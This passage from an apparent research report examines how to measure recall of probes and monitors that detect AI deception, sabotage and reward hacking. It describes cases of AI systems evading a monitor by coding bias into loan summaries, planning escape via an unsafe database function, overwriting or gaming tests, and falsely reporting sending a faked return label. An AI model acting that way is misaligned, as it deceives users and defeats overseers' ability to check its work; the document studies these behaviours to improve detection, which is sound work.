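A developer who has found a handful of natural positives can train a detector on them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with one to ten real positives in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails, which were natural positives, and dishonest answers, which were elicited.

Probes trained on the same positives performed better with many more negatives (1,750 ordinary emails for spam, 340 honest answers for dishonesty) than with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Averaged over the five best probes, AUROC rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, and recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, most of the benefit disappeared.

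Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write variations on the real spam. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made most probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

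They kept only emails that the underlying language model classified correctly when asked, so their data left out spam that the model misclassified and were easier than real traffic in that respect. The aim was to test whether a probe can extract information the model already has. To measure what share of all spam a probe catches, a developer would have to count the excluded spam too.

Other studies also found that a small amount of data from the target source improves a detector considerably. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes trained on generated conversations had an average AUROC of 0.91 on other data. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised this to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

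*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) includes a rare test on data from actual use. Probes trained on a simulated hacking campaign worked well on new transcripts from the same campaign. Adding transcripts from deployment and from outside vendors to the training data improved all three probes on other transcripts from those sources. For one probe, partial AUROC rose by 0.138 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.148). Tests on the campaign alone would not have shown how much the probes could improve on this other data.

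But a positive used for training can't also test the detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim had plenty of spam left for testing, but a developer with only ten cases of sabotage would have few left, if any. One compromise is to train ten detectors, each with a different case left out, and test each on its left-out case. If the ten cases are independent and every detector catches its left-out case, the lower limit on recall is roughly 74%, as it would be for a single detector that caught ten out of ten. That limit applies to detectors trained on nine positives, but the final detector, trained on all ten, should be about as good.

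### What predicted transfer

Good results on familiar data did not predict good results on unfamiliar data. The lie detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, and the guard models caught 91% of familiar harmful replies, but both did much worse on unfamiliar data. In the scheming study, better results on the generated data led to better test results only up to a point.

Hopkins and colleagues found that similarity in form predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted the internal activations of one of their guard models. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near that line, while insecure code and dishonesty about tools lay far from it. The guard model built on Gemma caught many more of the sycophantic and controlling replies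 than of the other two kinds.

More varied training data did not consistently improve recall. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and measured its recall on the seventh. Some kinds resemble one another, so recall could be high only because one of the six was similar to the seventh. The researchers therefore compared this recall with the share of cases of the seventh kind caught by at least one of six separate guard models, each trained on one of the other kinds. Training on all six together did clearly better for scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most kinds.

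The steady improvement with more FIBS data is consistent with this, because Hollinsworth and colleagues took equal numbers of transcripts from all 28 families at every dataset size. They increased the amount of data but not its variety.

The concept itself also matters, as the difference between high-stakes situations and instruction-following shows. Checkervarty proposes a way to estimate this before testing. Suppose that a concept covers *K* kinds of conversation, and that probes trained on one kind have an AUROC of *T* on the others. The number of mixed samples needed to match one sample of the test's own kind is then about

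1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

Instruction-following had six kinds and a *T* of 0.59 on real data. The formula gave 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. With only generated data, *T* was 0.80 and the formula gave 3.0, less than half of the measured 6.3. The formula ranked the three concepts correctly in both cases, but a developer who relied on generated data would have planned for too few samples. *T* also didn't show which kinds within a concept would be hardest.

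Detectors generally performed better with larger underlying models. In the FIBS tests on SHADE-Arena, the best probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 14% for an agent built on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 46% with 9 billion parameters and 75% with 27 billion. Recall stayed at about 75% for models up to 397 billion. Each agent produced its own runs, so the probes were not all tested on the same ones. Feng and colleagues' guard models also improved with size, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives.

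### From AUROC to recall in use

Most of these studies used test sets with similar numbers of positives and negatives and reported mainly AUROC. This balance doesn't distort AUROC, recall or the false positive rate, because none of them depends on prevalence. But recall at a low false positive rate can't be calculated from AUROC alone, because it depends on the shape of the score distributions.

A rough guide assumes that the scores of positives and of negatives follow bell curves of the same width. Then

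recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(false positive rate))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of 50% at a 1% false positive rate and 22% at 0.1%. The lie detectors' AUROC of 0.70–0.75 on unfamiliar lies would mean a recall of only 6–8% at a 1% false positive rate. Real scores can depart a long way from this pattern:

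| Detector | Test positives | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives, by the formula | Recall at 1% false positives, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for high-stakes situations | Existing conversations | 0.91 | 33% | about 43% |
| FIBS probe | Sabotage by Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 72% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sabotage by Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 68% | 35% |
| FIBS probe | Sabotage by Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 85% | 92% |
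| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sabotage by Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 61% | 48% |

On sabotage by Qwen3.5-397B, the AUROCs of the FIBS probe and Haiku differ by only 0.004, but the probe caught twice as many positives. This may be partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues treated Haiku's refusals to answer as maximum suspicion, so refusals on harmless steps used up some of the permitted false alarms. But Haiku refused to answer on very few of Kimi K3's steps, and its recall there was still far below the probe's.

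AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their spam probes on text messages instead of emails. In that test, training with extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points.

Partial AUROC is closer to what a developer needs, but a range of false positive rates from 0 to 20% is still wide. A detector that caught nothing below a false positive rate of 2.7% and everything from there on would score about 0.866, the same as the best result Storf and colleagues got from their search over prompts. Nothing suggests that their detector behaves this way, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

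Balanced test sets can also contain too few negatives to measure recall at a low false positive rate. Checkervarty's smallest test set has 86 conversations, 43 of them negative, so one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds on 2,160 safe conversations, where a 1% rate means about 22 false alarms. At the running example's alert rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on only two of those conversations.

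In the FIBS tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test's own negatives. This guarantees a false positive rate of about 1% on those negatives but not on new traffic. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments.

The results can also depend on whether steps or whole runs are counted. The FIBS figures count steps, and the runs of Qwen3.5-397B on BashArena averaged about 66 steps. If each step of an honest run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 48% of 66-step honest runs would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the actual share should be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. The share of sabotaged runs that the probe catches may also be higher than 73%, because one flagged step is enough to bring a run to a reviewer's attention. A developer who reviews whole transcripts would need to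 measure both rates again per transcript.

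## When reviewers cannot agree what counts as a positive

Recall depends on what counts as a positive, and for some targets, careful experts disagree about that even after reading the whole transcript. Labelling more transcripts doesn't help, because the experts have the same disputes about the new ones.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in 2025 with its detector of intentional misalignment, whose recall had varied widely between sources of positives. At one threshold, the detector flagged about 1% of ordinary transcripts, and staff reviewed 25 of those flagged. They judged six to be clear positives, five to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous. Most of the ambiguous ones involved jailbreaks, code with both harmless and harmful uses, or made-up answers. A model that makes up an answer may be deceiving its user or may just be wrong.

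Precision is 6/25 (24%) if none of the ambiguous transcripts are positives, and 20/25 (80%) if all of them are. Sampling error widens this range further, from 9% (the lower end of the exact 95% interval for 24%) to 93% (the upper end of the interval for 80%). Reviewing more flags would bring those outer limits closer to 24% and 80%, but only a rule for the ambiguous cases could narrow the gap between 24% and 80%.

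### A range for recall

Ambiguous cases among the unflagged transcripts widen the range for recall in the same way. Suppose reviewers sort the sabotage detector's 1,000 flagged transcripts in the institute's proportions, into 240 clear positives, 560 ambiguous cases and 200 false alarms. Suppose they also manage to read all 999,000 unflagged transcripts, and find 160 clear positives and 1,000 ambiguous cases. There is no sampling error left, but recall could still be anything from 17% to 83%:

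| Treatment of ambiguous cases | Flagged positives | Unflagged positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unflagged ones count as positives | 240 | 1,160 | 17% |
| All count as positives | 800 | 1,160 | 41% |
| None count as positives | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Only the flagged ones count as positives | 800 | 160 | 83% |

The general limits are

lowest recall = clear flagged / (clear flagged + clear unflagged + ambiguous unflagged)

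highest recall = (clear flagged + ambiguous flagged) / (clear flagged + ambiguous flagged + clear unflagged)

If the flagged and unflagged ambiguous cases are alike, a consistent rule would treat them alike, and the extremes are unlikely. But if the flagged ones are mostly code with two possible uses and the unflagged ones are mostly made-up answers, a definition that includes the made-up answers but not the code would give a recall near 17%.

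Developers can hide this range without meaning to. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a language model to label deception, tells it to answer "none" when the evidence is unclear, and states that "none" means insufficient evidence, not honesty. In the example, a developer who treated every "none" as a negative would report 60% recall without mentioning the 1,560 ambiguous cases.

Adding reviewers can average out random mistakes, but not disagreement about a definition. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes treating each reviewer's label as a valid sample from a range of views. If half of all qualified reviewers would call each ambiguous case a positive, the detector's recall against the average reviewer is (240 + 280) / (240 + 280 + 160 + 500), or 44%. This figure is well defined, but it measures agreement with reviewers, who may be wrong about what the agent was doing.

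Comparing two detectors' recall is easier because both recalls have the same denominator. The ranking depends only on positives that one detector flags and the other doesn't, so developers can ignore disputes about cases on which the detectors agree. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't hold for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The labels of those cases can change which detector has the higher F1.

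Ambiguous cases may be especially common among a detector's misses. In the institute's example, an agent finds a database function with no protection against malicious commands, writes in its notes that this is a great opportunity to escape, and then uses the function unsafely. Without the note, the transcript would look like an honest mistake, so a tester who deletes the note to get the transcript past the detector also removes the reason for calling the transcript a positive.

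### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To decide whether a transcript meets that definition, a reviewer has to make a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and that claim can be wrong in several ways.

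A model's habit can look like a deliberate plan. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Because the summaries would look the same either way, researchers would have to vary the situation to tell the difference, for example by telling the model that nobody will check its summary and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

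Role-play may look like intent to deceive. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House after a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, in the style of a novel: "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". Under MASK, this answer would count as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written various MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

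A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. A test based on the assumption that Gemini still knew its identity would label its claim to be Qwen as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. When it was instead told to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the claim when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case the claim was honest.

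Mistakes like these can make the worse detector look better. Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labeled "deceptive", of which 40 show strategic deception and 60 show role-play. A detector meant to find strategic deception would have a measured recall of only 40% if it caught all of the strategic deception and none of the role-play, but 60% if it caught all of the role-play and none of the strategic deception.

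The choice of definition can reverse a result. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given while the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character's beliefs. In one test they placed a true answer and a false one after the same character prompt, and their own detector for Llama 3.3 70B told them apart with an AUROC of 0.976. If a lie were instead defined as an answer that contradicts the character's beliefs, every label in that test would switch, their detector's AUROC would fall to 0.024, and an older detector's would rise from 0.328 to 0.672. They chose their definition because users see the same false content whatever the model's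 reason for producing it. That reason makes sense for protecting users from false content, but not for finding models with hidden plans.

### Detecting falsehoods instead

Developers could avoid judging intent by looking for statements the model believes are false. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this because such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this approach for the FIBS dataset. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once pressure to say otherwise is removed, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

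Most of FIBS relies on evidence in the conversation, so a reviewer can check the label without knowing anything about the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used another language model's judgments as the standard and estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. In the lie-detector study by Hopkins and colleagues, by comparison, a review changed about a quarter of the labels.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that this approach avoids "many, but not all" of the problems. It leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and reviewers must still judge what the model believes when the conversation doesn't make that clear. Checking a single statement can also miss other falsehoods. In another MASK prompt, a church's assistant knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model said yes, but invented reassuring details about where the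 rodents were and who was dealing with them. MASK labelled the reply honest because the model had told the truth about the one fact it checked.

### Fine-tuned models and natural cases

Another option is to train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. Nobody could label these denials from the transcripts alone. Their detector caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

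These labels depend on the assumption that training produced the belief. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and that researchers have to check its beliefs by the same uncertain methods they use for any other model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of published fine-tuned models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One had been trained to believe that its user was female, but it assumed a male user 23% of the time in situations where that belief should have mattered.

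Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models and tested some of them indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of such tests, depending on the underlying model. This is better evidence of belief, but it introduces a circularity, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a test set built this way can contain only lies that researchers can already expose.

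An advantage of natural cases is that reviewers can compare what an agent does with what it says, as when it deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests passed. But Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in real use often has more possible explanations than behaviour in an experiment, and that much of it is probably closer to a reflex than a plan. Current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all, in which case there are no natural positives to find.

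### Labels taken from written reasoning

A transcript is a clear positive if the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead its user, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But labellers who rely on the reasoning will count a deceptive transcript as a negative if the model never states its intent.

Suppose 1,000 transcripts really are deceptive:

| | Deceptive transcripts | Flagged by the detector | Label based on the reasoning |
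|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its intent | 600 | 570 (95%) | Positive |
| Model doesn't state it | 400 | 40 (10%) | Negative |

Measured recall, which covers only the deceptive transcripts in which the model states its intent, is 570/600, or 95%. True recall, which covers all the deceptive transcripts, is 610/1,000, or 61%. If *s* is the share of deceptive transcripts in which the model states its intent, true recall is the weighted average 95% × *s* + 10% × (1 − *s*), where 10% is the detector's recall on the rest. A detector that only searched the reasoning for talk of deceiving people could do very well on a test with these labels.

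These labels also make a better detector look worse. If a new detector catches 240 of the 400 unstated cases instead of 40, true recall rises to 81%, but measured recall stays at 95% and the extra catches count as false alarms. Even with no other false alarms, measured precision falls from 93% to 70%, so developers would probably reject the new detector.

Nobody knows *s* for deception, but related experiments suggest that it varies widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. If *s* had the same range, the true recall of the detector in the table would be anywhere from 44% to 86%, while its measured recall would stay at 95%. This is only a rough guide, because failing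 to mention a hint isn't the same as hiding a plan. The acknowledgement rate also depends on how the answers are judged, as three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 answers.

For elaborate schemes, *s* may currently be close to 1. Smith and colleagues note that today's models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. They expect this to become less dependable as models learn to do more without written reasoning or to disguise what they write. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a stated motive can disappear while the behaviour remains. They trained coding models to add more notes about data types when a task looked like a test. After they resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing was left, the model still added the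 notes 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

Cooney and colleagues show how labels based on reasoning favour some detectors over others. To verify their models' beliefs, they kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They then compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82. The three detectors that relied on other signals had medians between 0.50 and 0.65, although they had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the same underlying models told when instructed to. Cooney and colleagues say that the language model's lead is partly an artefact of their selection, which guaranteed that the reasoning it read contained clear signs of belief.

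### Generalisation that nobody can test

Detectors trained on simple lies might also catch strategic deception, in which case these problems may not matter. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that there is currently no way to test it. A company would need evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment because of an alert, particularly if the model had done nothing visibly wrong.

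Existing experiments on transfer can't establish how well a detector would transfer to strategic deception. The FIBS detectors transferred well to sabotage, but the lie detectors of Hopkins and colleagues transferred poorly to unfamiliar lies. Researchers could label the test cases in both studies. Without labelled cases of strategic deception, we can't tell which result is the better guide to it.

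This seems to be a strong objection to stating any recall for strategic deception, but a weaker objection to using the detectors. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be one useful tool among several for auditing models. The weak hope requires only that a detector's alerts lead auditors to real problems more often than chance would.

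Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to test usefulness without labelling any lies. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is helping. The test does not measure recall, and the detector might have learned only to spot each player's role.

### Targets that a program can check

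Developers can also choose a target that doesn't depend on beliefs, such as tampering with tests. Smith and colleagues call such specific targets "significantly harder-to-fake", though they regard detecting them as a different problem from detecting strategic deception. All six of the institute's clear positives came from METR's collection of transcripts, which includes agents that tampered with the code that scored them. The sample is tiny, but it fits the idea that reviewers agree more easily about acts than about motives.

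Labels based on a checkable act can also catch positives that a model's reasoning hides. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies models that fix faulty code by writing a table of the answers that the visible tests expect, while their reasoning describes a search for the bug. Reviewers who relied on the reasoning would label this as honest work, but anyone who reads the code can see the table.

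*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into an agent's tasks, such as a hidden file that contains the solution, so that a program can record every time the agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to command-line tasks. A detector's recall on these loopholes can be measured without reviewers, but the measurement doesn't cover loopholes that the designers didn't think of.

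Some kinds of deception can be made nearly as easy to check. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an agent tells its user with the record of what it did, and makes no claim about the agent's intent. One agent couldn't open a return label it was supposed to forward, so it wrote a text file with the same name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the label. A language model judged each run three times, and the paper reports runs without a clear verdict separately. For Claude Opus 5, 472 of 477 runs had a verdict and none was deceptive, so at most about 1% of all runs were. For GPT-6 Astra, only 405 runs had a verdict, and seven of those were deceptive. The reported rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be anything from 1.5% to 17%, depending on how many of the other 72 were deceptive.

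A narrow definition of a positive is only useful if it covers the behaviour that matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes coding models that could overwrite the tests used to score them. It counts a response as reward hacking only if the model overwrote the test and failed to write a correct solution. In one experiment, the researchers used perfect labels to remove every such response from training, which is equivalent to a detector with 100% recall. Reward hacking still emerged in four of ten training runs. Responses that overwrote the test but also solved the problem didn't meet the definition, so they stayed in the training data. The models therefore kept learning to overwrite tests. If the definition had covered every overwritten test, the same detector's recall would have been below 100%, and the developers could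 have seen the gap before training began.
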